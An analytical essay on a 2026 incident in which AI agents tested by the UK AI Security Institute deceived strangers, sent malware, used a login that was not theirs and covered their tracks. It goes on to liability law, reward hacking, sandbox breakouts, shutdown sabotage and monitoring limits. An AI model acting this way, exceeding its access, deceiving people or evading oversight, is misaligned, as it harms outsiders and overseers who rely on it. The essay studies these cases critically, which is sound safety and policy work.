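AISI has no model to sell, but it has an interest in finding dangers because it exists to look for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, remarked that founding AISI looks like a shrewder decision every day, with agents hacking governments in the headlines. Other evaluators face distrust too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

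But AISI also has a reason not to embarrass AI companies. It has no legal power to make them share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. It nevertheless named Anthropic's model as the source of 17 of the 19 actions. It also published its own faulty set-up and paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It could not have invented the main events, because the student Sinan Can Demir and GitHub have both confirmed parts of them. If AISI had only wanted alarming results, it could have got them from simulations without involving strangers, as it did in September with GPT-6 Astra.

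## Whether the acts were crimes and who would answer for them

Several commentators treated the summer's incidents as crimes. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* put the phrase "first felony" under its headline and opened with AISI's report. The phrase was originally about a different incident and came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term dangers of superhuman AI.

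Soares told The New York Times, speaking of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, that the models had chosen by themselves to commit "cybercrimes" for which a person would face heavy punishment. He added, "It's, in a sense, GPT's first felony", referring to OpenAI's family of models. The interview also appeared as The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). The Week changed "GPT's" to "artificial intelligence's" and applied the remark to Anthropic's incidents as well. Readers could easily take the remark as a verdict on AISI's case, in which a model from a company other than OpenAI took nearly all the actions and the main attack failed.

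The words "in a sense" also matter, because it is doubtful that anyone had committed a felony in the legal sense. (England abolished that category of crime in 1967, though American law still uses it.)

Marc Rogers, an ethical hacker, made a similar point to Politico, in a remark quoted by The Week. He said the hacking attempts would lead to "clear and vigorous prosecution" if they had been "human-originated". This does not show that a crime took place when an agent made them, because hacking offences require both an act and a state of mind. A person who sends malware to a stranger under a false name almost always knows what they are doing, but without such a person the required state of mind is missing.

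### What the Computer Misuse Act requires

The main British hacking law is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. In simplified form, its offences are these.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a computer do something in order to gain access to programs or data | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2 | Committing a section 1 offence as a step towards a more serious crime | As for section 1, plus intent to commit or assist the further crime | 5 years |
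| 3 | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends such damage or is reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
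| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for hacking offences, including software | Intends their use in an offence or, for a supplier, believes it likely | 2 years |

In English criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it.

A person who had done what the Mythos 5 agent did would very likely have committed an offence under section 1. The offence is complete once someone makes any computer do anything with the intention of gaining access, so the government's point that the attempts failed would be no defence. Emailing a maintainer a malicious file would probably be enough, even if the maintainer never opened it. Trying to log in to a real developer's account, as Mythos 5 did in another run, is an even simpler case. Writing the malware could also fall under section 3A.

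An offence under section 3 is less certain, because a program that secretly gives an attacker access doesn't necessarily impair anything. Nothing AISI has described comes close to an offence under section 3ZA. Inventing a German engineer is not in itself an offence under this Act, which protects computers and doesn't cover deceiving people. But it would be good evidence of knowing that the conduct was unauthorised, since people rarely invent witnesses for something they think they are allowed to do.

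The victims' location would not protect this hypothetical hacker either, because section 1 covers anyone who was in the relevant part of the United Kingdom when they acted, wherever the victims and their machines were. So Rogers is right about a human attacker, who would have committed at least one offence and probably several.

### Why an agent cannot be a defendant

Only "a person" can commit these offences. The law treats companies as persons, but no law does the same for AI. The law firm Freshfields states the usual starting point, that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

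Freshfields was describing a statement of 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group. The statement is about civil claims over accidental harm, not criminal trials. It is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

Better evidence of what the agent believed would not make it a defendant. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Such an admission from a human would be strong evidence of knowledge. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that analysed AISI's report in early August, thought an agent's awareness might affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision but would not by itself settle any legal test of intent.

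People can commit crimes through an agent. Someone who tells an agent to hack a bank is guilty, and section 3 expressly covers "causing an act to be done". AISI's case is harder because nobody told the agent to attack strangers.

### The institute's staff

To convict a member of AISI's staff under section 1, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person intended to gain access they knew to be unauthorised. The staff intended the agents to break into only AISI's own computers. Under the Act, the intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, which covers hackers who don't care whose machine they get into, but not people who wanted only access they were entitled to give. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) similarly said that the intent section 1 requires did not appear to be present in OpenAI's incident.

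Showing that AISI was reckless would not solve this problem. In section 3, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the accused must still know that they are doing or causing something unauthorised. AISI was arguably reckless, since it had switched off the filters, opened the connection and failed to revisit an old judgment about the risk.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that the section would not seem to apply where the human did not know that there would be an act against somebody else's computer. The analysis dates from July and concerns OpenAI, but the reasoning also applies to AISI, which wrote that it had not anticipated that agents would use the internet connection to target real people. The law firm also stressed that it is "untested" how the law's requirements of knowledge and intent apply to an agent's operator.

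A prosecutor would have a stronger case if a message showed that someone at AISI suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to check, because English courts can treat that as knowledge. Nothing published suggests that this happened.

AISI's defence would be weaker a second time. Mishcon de Reya warned on 23 July that the next organisation in OpenAI's position might find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. AISI began its runs two days later. Foreseeing a risk still differs from intending or knowing, but the difference can become very small.

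If a laboratory now repeated AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 under the same conditions, the chance that no run would include an unsanctioned action would be about one in 24,000, assuming July's rate and independent runs. In murder cases, English courts have allowed juries to find intention where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain. No court has tested whether that rule extends to someone who starts an agent, and some of the unsanctioned actions were probably not computer offences. Even so, the laboratory would be taking a much greater legal risk than AISI took in July.

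### The institute itself

AISI as an organisation would be harder to prosecute than its staff. An organisation can have criminal intent only through the people in it, so if none of them had the necessary intent, neither did AISI. AISI is also part of a government department, and British statutes generally bind the Crown (here, the state) only if they state or clearly imply that they do. The sections that create the hacking offences do not mention the Crown, so it is uncertain whether they apply to a government laboratory.

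A civil claim is more realistic, because negligence requires no intent and people have been able to sue the Crown for it since 1947. The claimant must show that AISI owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them damage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects such claims to raise fewer conceptual difficulties than criminal charges. AISI published much of the evidence for a breach in its incident report.

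The student Sinan Can Demir and the maintainer would have more trouble with the other requirements. A court might doubt that AISI owed a duty to every stranger its agents could reach online. Negligence law also does not ordinarily compensate people for annoyance or a few wasted hours. A claim would look much stronger if the corrupted code had reached the project's users and destroyed their data.

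Victims might prefer a rule that made AISI automatically liable for its agent. Under vicarious liability, employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer is blameless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer left open whether this could extend to AI agents. The taskforce had rejected the idea about two weeks earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce reasoned that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person.

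The taskforce accepts that an employer can be liable when a human employee negligently misuses AI, which is the kind of liability that would fit AISI's case. It also accepts that those who owe a duty they cannot delegate, as hospitals do to their patients, can be liable without negligence. AISI had no comparable relationship with the people its agents approached.

GitHub may have the simplest claim. Lowenstein Sandler suggested that breach of contract could be "the most immediate legal hook", and GitHub has confirmed that the agents broke its terms of service. GitHub would have to show that those terms bound AISI even though an agent had opened the accounts under false names, and what the breach had cost. GitHub worked with AISI to clean up instead of bringing a claim.

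The evidence would pose problems in any of these cases. Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that records outside the agent's control became more important because the agent had rewritten the public history of its code. AISI also had only a summary of the agent's reasoning, which it cautioned might be less faithful than the original.

### The developer

Anthropic trained the model but did not set the task or open the connection. The most likely criminal charge would be supplying a hacking tool under section 3A, since a model is presumably a program and AISI had it with the filters off. But the supplier must believe that somebody is likely to use the tool in an offence, and Anthropic was supplying a government tester for lawful work. The charge is also circular, because if nobody commits an offence when an agent strays, nobody has used the model to commit one. Because Anthropic is American, the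 prosecutor would also have to show a sufficient link with Britain.

Legal IT Insider reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable in civil law for unforeseeable downstream harms. A claimant would probably argue that this harm was foreseeable, because Mythos 5 had already uploaded malware to a public software library in one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. AISI's agents kept running until 28 July. A court would want to know when Anthropic first learned of the earlier attack and whether it warned AISI.

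If both AISI and Anthropic had broken a duty of care, the claimant might not have to prove that either breach was decisive by itself. English courts sometimes require only that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage, as in some industrial disease cases. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do the same for AI.

### The American theory of recklessness

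Some American lawyers think US law could go further. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written the day before AISI's disclosure, discusses the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. The lawyers think a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks could plausibly face a charge. That description fits AISI's test even better than OpenAI's, where the only outside connection was supposed to be a proxy for fetching software.

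Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeal court in 1991 upheld Morris's conviction over a self-replicating program. It had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. The program resembles a runaway agent, but the case doesn't help much with intent, because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and only the damage was unintended. AISI's staff intended neither the intrusion nor the damage. The American offence, like section 3 of the British Act, still requires a deliberate intrusion before recklessness about the damage becomes relevant.

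Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Experts interviewed for Newman's *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (2026) thought hacking laws seemed a poor fit because they require intent, and expected that only litigation would settle the matter. One of them, Lauren Yu of the American Civil Liberties Union, said that using an AI agent "shouldn't somehow absolve you of any liability", but that much would depend on the facts.

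### If nobody is guilty

On the published facts, probably nobody committed a crime under the Computer Misuse Act. Mishcon de Reya called this kind of result a potential gap in the law and asked whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Rogers told Politico it was time for "a serious discussion about updates to existing computer security law", though The Week does not report which updates he has in mind.

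English law leaves most careless harm to the civil courts, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake. But the law makes exceptions for some dangerous activities, such as driving, and running a highly capable hacking agent on the open internet is a fair candidate for another. A badly drafted offence would fall hardest on testers who look for bad behaviour and publish what they find. An offence of running such an agent without reasonable precautions would be less likely to discourage them than one based on what the agent did.

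Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" has also become part of this argument. According to Ahmed, Crawford spoke about the shell game at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona earlier in 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures, and said it was "not going to be acceptable".

Her complaint fits ordinary commercial use, which involves a chain of companies, better than AISI's case, in which a single public body designed and ran the test. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute was fairly clearly responsible for the test, but it is much less clear that it would face any legal penalty.

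### Police, claims and official answers

In August The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, and whether any of the people affected were considering legal action. The Cabinet Office did not immediately respond. By early December no later answer had become public, nor had any police investigation, prosecution or civil claim over AISI's test.

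AISI briefed the NCSC on the day it found the problem, Out-Law reported, but the NCSC does not investigate crimes. Hugging Face contacted the FBI about its own break-in, according to The Star, and at that point it did not know who had attacked it. Demir had less reason to ask the police to find the culprit, because he learned that he had been arguing with one of AISI's AI agents.

Parliament has not pursued the question much either. In a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's and whether they were adequate. It did not ask about AISI's own incident, the police or criminal liability, although AISI had published its report a month earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials had called for new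 scrutiny and regulation of the industry in response to the summer's disclosures.

The lack of a known case does not mean the police cleared anyone. They may have read AISI's report and found no suspect with the necessary intent, or nobody may have asked them to investigate.

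## Whether guardrails and constitutions are enough

If nobody is likely to be penalised for July's attacks, the main protection against a repeat is the safeguards developers and operators build into and around their models. Several commentators took AISI's report as a sign that these safeguards don't work. They often treated the safeguards as a single thing, although AISI had switched off one part and left another in place.

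### What the test can show about each safeguard

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so the incident is not evidence that they fail. The most direct evidence about them is Anthropic's statement that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 and has a commercial interest in saying so.

A good cyber classifier would still cover only part of the problem, because it detects hacking. In July the false endorsements came with malware, and blocking the malware would probably have ended the scheme. But the classifier would miss an agent that invented a satisfied customer to win a contract without any hacking.

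The alignment training was still in place, so the incident counts against it. AISI accepted this in October, when it investigated how alignment failures had contributed, alongside its work on sandboxing and monitoring. Nine bad runs out of 43 show that the training does not reliably prevent such conduct by itself, but they don't show that it has no effect. Before its attack, the agent in the worst run had ruled out a different approach because it would cause real-world harm, and a version of the model without the training might have misbehaved far more often.

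### Olson's case against relying on training

On 18 August Olson (2026), in *AI's original sin is written into its training*, argued that readers should be wary when leading AI companies say they can solve this problem. Parmy Olson is a technology columnist for Bloomberg, and the argument has four premises:

- Anthropic trained its models to put safety and honesty first, so Mythos 5 should not have lied even without its filters, but it did.
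- Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical score for what it does and shifts towards whatever scores well. This rewards success, not honesty.
- Anthropic's constitution runs to 23,000 words, but no document can account for the near-infinite situations a model may meet.
- Telling a model not to cheat doesn't seem to help much.

The first premise is sound, but newer evidence has weakened the last one. Olson relied on tests by METR, in which a model that OpenAI released in 2025 cheated just as often after METR told it not to. The model also broke the rules in 14 of 20 attempts at a task when METR told it that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. But in AISI's autumn experiments, explicit limits stopped most of the attacks by Mythos 5 and most of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned actions. Plain instructions now make a large difference, but they aren't reliable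 enough to depend on when strangers' computers are at risk.

Olson is right that no document can list every case, but the failure in July was in getting the model to follow the constitution. Any ordinary rule about honesty covers inventing an engineer to vouch for malware. Anthropic also wrote the constitution to explain its reasons, so that a model could apply them to cases nobody had listed.

Five days before Olson's column, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) described documents that encode a model's values as alignment's "highest-leverage point". The paper is about American law, particularly whether the government may regulate what such documents contain. Its claim is compatible with Olson's conclusion, because the text may be the best place to intervene and still have little effect if training doesn't make the model follow it.

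The historian Jill Lepore had raised a different objection in March 2026, in The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* She saw the constitution as a striking transfer of public responsibility from constitutional government to private technology firms. Better training would not answer this objection, and would make it matter more who writes the constitution, because the document would have more effect.

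### How training can teach cheating

Garrison Lovely had already made the point about reinforcement learning more carefully in Obsolete in early August. Older chatbots learned to predict text and please human raters. Since late 2024, Lovely wrote, companies have increasingly also rewarded models for reaching a specific goal, such as fixing a software bug. That makes the models better at completing tasks but also teaches them to cheat. Recently they became capable enough that cheating can mean breaking into somebody's real system.

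Suppose a model asked to repair a program can pass the automatic tests either by fixing the program or by altering the tests. If the checker can't detect the difference, both earn the same score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its high-scoring attempts. When the model can make an honest repair nine times in ten, altering the tests raises its score very little. On a task it almost never solves honestly, nearly all of its high scores come from altering the tests, so training on the hardest tasks reinforces cheating the most. This fits AISI's suspicion that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions.

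Lovely also drew on "AI 2027", a forecast written as a story, in which developers train their agents mostly on hard tasks and only a little on honesty. The agents end up with the habits that scored best in training. Lovely called this largely speculative but saw signs of it in experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In those experiments, OpenAI's Codex Mini sabotaged its virtual environment to avoid a shutdown. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thought that training on hundreds of thousands of coding and maths problems teaches models to get round obstacles.

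The mechanism is plausible, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspected something similar when they found Mythos 5 reasoning its way to convenient conclusions. But on its own it doesn't explain why models behave so differently. All the leading developers use reinforcement learning, yet five of the seven models in AISI's July test never strayed, and Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often in simulation. Differences that large must depend on the details of training, such as which tricks the checkers miss and how heavily the developer penalises the ones they catch.

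Olson's phrase "original sin" has the same problem, since it implies a defect that every model inherits. Olson quoted Connor Leahy, who runs the American arm of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, as saying that "Reinforcement learning doesn't reward truth or goodness." Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scorer measures, and developers can score honesty too. But they find honesty much harder to score than whether a program works, which may be why success gets so much more of the reward.

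### Tim Hua's 10,000 breakouts

Lovely cites AI safety researcher Tim Hua, who estimated that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, "Broke sandboxes in ~10,000 RL rollouts" and was probably rewarded for it. A rollout is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning (RL).

According to Anthropic's own report, the model tried to reach the internet in roughly 0.05 per cent of its training episodes, and about one attempt in five succeeded. That is about one success in every 10,000 episodes, so 10,000 successes imply about 100 million episodes. Hua extrapolated that total from public data, and the estimated number of successes is proportional to it.

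| Training episodes | Attempts to reach the internet | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 100 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the two rates hold throughout training, not only in the part Anthropic examined, and that each success was a real breakout rather than the discovery of a connection somebody had left open. The claim about reward also requires the agent to complete the task after getting online, because it earns no reward if it fails.

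Even at a rate of one episode in 10,000, the breakouts might have affected what the model learned if they were concentrated in tasks it otherwise failed, because they would have supplied much of the available reward there. They would have taught it little if they were scattered across tasks it could already do. Anthropic could check which tasks they occurred in, but outsiders can't.

Lovely went further and suggested that this experience may have trained the model to hack better than people do. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Hua's figures are weak evidence against that account, because even 10,000 breakouts would be a tiny part of the model's practice. The figures are also for Mythos Preview, and would apply to Mythos 5 only if it inherited the habit or went through similar training. The estimate is a reason to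 look at the training records, but it is too uncertain to explain what happened in July.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation, so the effectiveness of alignment training depends on generalisation, or how far conduct learned in one setting carries over to others. Anthropic's researchers published evidence of both good and poor generalisation in 2026.

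*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero in tests where the model itself faced a fictional dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution helped too, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Practice on cases that closely resembled the test raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits.

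Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update sets out research priorities and gives no experimental evidence for these claims, but Lindsey works for the company with the most reason to say the opposite.

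The two conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found a method that improved only the test score, which is what Lindsey complains about. Their more successful methods gave the model reasons and examples from quite different settings, which counts somewhat against Olson's dismissal of a long document about honesty.

Neither finding settles the question for an agent like the one in July. A fictional dilemma is very different from a day-long hacking task with a live internet connection. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person, it often answered correctly but attacked anyway. Whatever it had learned about honesty affected its answers but mostly didn't carry over to its actions during the task.

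AISI had seen a related weakness in Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the summer. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), published on 29 April by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discussed AISI's tests of the model. Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research work on its own, but when AISI gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and hid what it was doing in most of those cases. In Anthropic's October replays of the July attack, Mythos 5 behaved in much the same way, almost never stopping once it had begun.

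Verma and Tkeshelashvili also pointed to Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model does more harm when it fails, so risk can grow even as alignment training improves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater.

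### Limits that do not depend on the model

On 1 November, Bhushan (2026) pointed out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that AISI's agents had no need to escape, because they were able to do more than AISI intended. If that is the cause, the remedy is to narrow their access until they can do only what AISI intends. Electronic Specifier's *AI hasn’t gone rogue. It found the game we actually built* similarly argues that people confuse instructions with constraints. An agent instructed to leave outsiders alone can still reach them unless a constraint makes that impossible.

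The NCSC takes this approach in its interim guidance on agents from late August, which Heaton (2026) summarised for businesses in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The NCSC advises operators to decide first whether an agent needs only to make suggestions, to act with a person approving each step, or to act alone. The more freely the agent acts, the stronger the controls should be. They include a sandbox, a separate identity for each agent, human oversight and a way to shut the agent down. The NCSC also advises operators not to rely on the safety features built into the model.

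External controls also have weaknesses. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a bad excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues warned that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could become harder to monitor. Blocking the action itself avoids this problem, but the operator has to know in advance which actions to block.

*Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), an opinion piece published by Advisor Perspectives on 24 August and prompted partly by AISI's disclosure, took the optimistic view in its title. Leahy, by contrast, told Olson that a whole civilisation would have to work on the problem for generations. They may mean different problems. Keeping a test agent off the internet is fixable, and AISI largely managed it in two months. Making an agent trustworthy once it has access is much harder, and people mostly want agents that have access. A sandbox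 can't stop an agent that is allowed to write to a company's customers from lying to them.

In a small example of this, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude hacked a gym's booking system in Australia. Its user, Andrew Bird, had asked it to move him up a waiting list. According to Olson, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved him from fourth place to third. Axios (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Bird was an ordinary user, so the model presumably had its usual safeguards. If so, the case is modest evidence that those safeguards miss minor hacking, and AISI's test could not provide such evidence. Bird could have required the agent to get his approval for every step, but then using it might have saved him little effort.

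### What counts as loss of control

Strictly, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system, but many of the wider warnings use the phrase more loosely. The British government has also been vague about it. When a parliamentarian asked in February how the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined the term, Kanishka Narayan's reply on 5 March gave no definition. He said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that AISI was researching it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

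The July incident only partly met the strict definition. AISI failed to direct its agents, which targeted people it had never meant them to approach, and it failed to limit them for up to three days. It could stop them, but only once it had noticed them.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili list early signs of loss of control, including deception, acquiring resources without permission and self-preserving behaviour. AISI's agents clearly showed deception, and they used a login that wasn't theirs. The worst agent also covered its tracks and considered a new identity. This can look like self-preservation, but the agent seems to have been trying only to finish the task. Such signs are a reason to watch a model more closely, but they don't amount to loss of control.

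Using "loss of control" much more loosely produces alarming totals. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice June's number. The cases come from users' posts on X, collected by the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with AISI funding. Part of the rise may be due to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, which gave people a reason to post about misbehaving agents. More people were probably using agents, too. But the count misses cases like Demir's, in which the target mistakes the agent for a human. It can't show how fast the problem is growing, and most of the cases it includes are unlikely to meet the strict definition.

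### How far a failed attack supports the wider warnings

The New York Times journalist Katrin Bennhold once met Nate Soares, who believes that AI able to outthink humans across the board threatens humanity's survival. In a column that The Star reprinted on 5 August, Bennhold recalled thinking that writing about this threat was premature at best and scaremongering at worst. The summer's incidents convinced Bennhold that Soares's argument deserved a hearing, because models had gone rogue in ways they weren't capable of six months earlier. The Week quoted Bennhold as wanting an "intense debate" about AI escaping human control, a modest conclusion that the incidents support.

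Scientific American made a narrower argument, which the events of July support better. It argued that agents' ability to pursue goals is outpacing the systems meant to supervise them, and that an agent with a broad goal and access to the real world can do damage without any agenda of its own, desire for power or dislike of people. But this is an argument about accidents, and it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

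The failure of the July attack matters little to these arguments in so far as they concern what a model is inclined to do. The agent chose to deceive a stranger, and the stranger's good sense doesn't make that choice less informative. The failure matters more to claims about what agents can achieve, for which OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence because it worked.

Agents had impersonated a person before AISI's test. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), published on 9 September, described how OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. From 26 May, some of them edited under an administrator's name, using a lookalike account with one Cyrillic letter in the name. OpenAI apparently knew of this for months before it became public. Moody listed AISI's case among three in which agents had evaded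 containment. However, AISI's agents had not been cut off from the internet, so the wiki case resembles theirs more in the impersonation than in any escape.

The events of July are also fair evidence that operators can overlook such conduct. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* asked whether an ordinary customer would notice its rented model leaving the company network to spread malware, given that the laboratories and AISI had taken days to notice. Most customers don't give their agents day-long hacking tasks with the filters off, so the same conduct is less likely, but they also have fewer people watching for it.

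The incident offers much less support for the claim that people will be unable to stop such agents. AISI has not described any agent resisting a shutdown, and the evidence of such resistance comes from laboratory experiments such as Palisade's. Human extinction is even more remote, since it would require agents to escape notice for far longer, survive attempts to stop them and do harm on an enormous scale. The July incident makes the first condition easier to imagine but has almost no bearing on the other two.

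In early October, *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) described the summer's two competing interpretations, which were that the companies' test security was careless or that their models were about to get out of control. AISI's case doesn't require choosing between them, because better security would have hidden the model's habit without removing it.

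Rafael Behr of The Guardian compared AI to nuclear fission, which people could have "harnessed benignly" or put into warheads. The difference now, Behr wrote, is that several Manhattan Projects are competing for market share with trillions in borrowed money. The Week quoted this in its August article on rogue agents without saying what had prompted it. The quoted passage is about AI's capabilities and their spread and includes nothing about tests or deception, so it shouldn't be taken as a response to AISI's report.

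The comparison with building a warhead also fits the July incident only loosely, because nobody decided that an agent should deceive a student in Texas. A reactor accident would be a closer comparison. Behr's point about competition is more convincing. A company that delays a model to correct its behavior may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies may not use a training method even if it works.

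## Whether testing should become a legal duty

A law requiring every company to submit its models for testing could ease the competitive pressure on developers, because none would lose customers to a rival by waiting for the results. Britain had no such law in August 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, it has no AI-specific legislation, and existing laws and non-statutory principles apply to AI depending on how people use it. In a February answer published on Parallel Parliament, Narayan defended regulating nearly all AI "at the point of use".

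That makes sense for a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can assess. It is a poor fit for July's events, because the user was a government laboratory running a hacking exercise, and no sector regulator oversees such exercises.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give AISI access to their models before release under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported. Narayan said these agreements covered almost every frontier model from a Western company. He called this "really, really unique", since only the United States had anything similar. But a developer can withhold a model, and no AI law requires it to act on what AISI finds.

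Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues that the pledge relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities when Labour made it, and that those abilities now exist.

### What Narayan told Reuters, and when

Narayan made his best-known remark on the subject on 3 August, after the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and the day before AISI published its own. He told Sandle in an interview that if regulation came to seem the right way to protect the public, "of course, we will look at it". He added that he cared about outcomes and did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

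Narayan spoke to Sandle before AISI's findings were public, but the timing of the coverage could easily make his remarks look like a response to them. ITPro's *Reports* carried the remarks on 4 August, and eWeek's article on statutory testing appeared two days later. Narayan may have known about the findings privately, since AISI had briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on 28 July, but nothing he said to Sandle shows that he did. He also didn't say what would count as proof that voluntary testing had stopped working.

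### Pressure in Parliament

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put that question to him in a letter on 4 September. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, or was considering "additional statutory requirements". She also asked what ministers had discussed with developers about preventing models from bypassing controls, and how confident ministers were in the developers' own tests. Onwurah wanted an answer by 18 September and intended to publish it. Narayan covered the summer's incidents in a written statement on 7 September but announced no duty to test.

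On the same day, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and a statutory footing for AISI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). A licence goes further than a duty to test because a regulator can refuse it. Under a duty to test alone, a developer could release a model even after an alarming result.

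More than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). AISI's July findings are weak evidence for or against such a ban because they concern models already in use.

Parliament was also having trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting request made almost two months earlier. The date AISI then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. The complaint is minor, and AISI was busy with its own incident for much of the period. Still, a statute that gave AISI powers could also set out when it must answer to Parliament.

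### The arrangement falters in September

The voluntary system soon ran into difficulty. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, and did not publicly explain why. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations got access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

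The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also be a source of solutions. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also carried the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

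The reply was fair but incomplete. AISI did eventually get access to Mythos 5.1, since the model appears in the experiments it published in October. But it lost the chance to find a problem before customers had the model, which is the purpose of testing before release.

The release came four weeks after AISI's August report. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for the report, but an evaluator that depends on goodwill has to wonder whether its next critical report will lose it access to a model. A legal right of access would remove that worry.

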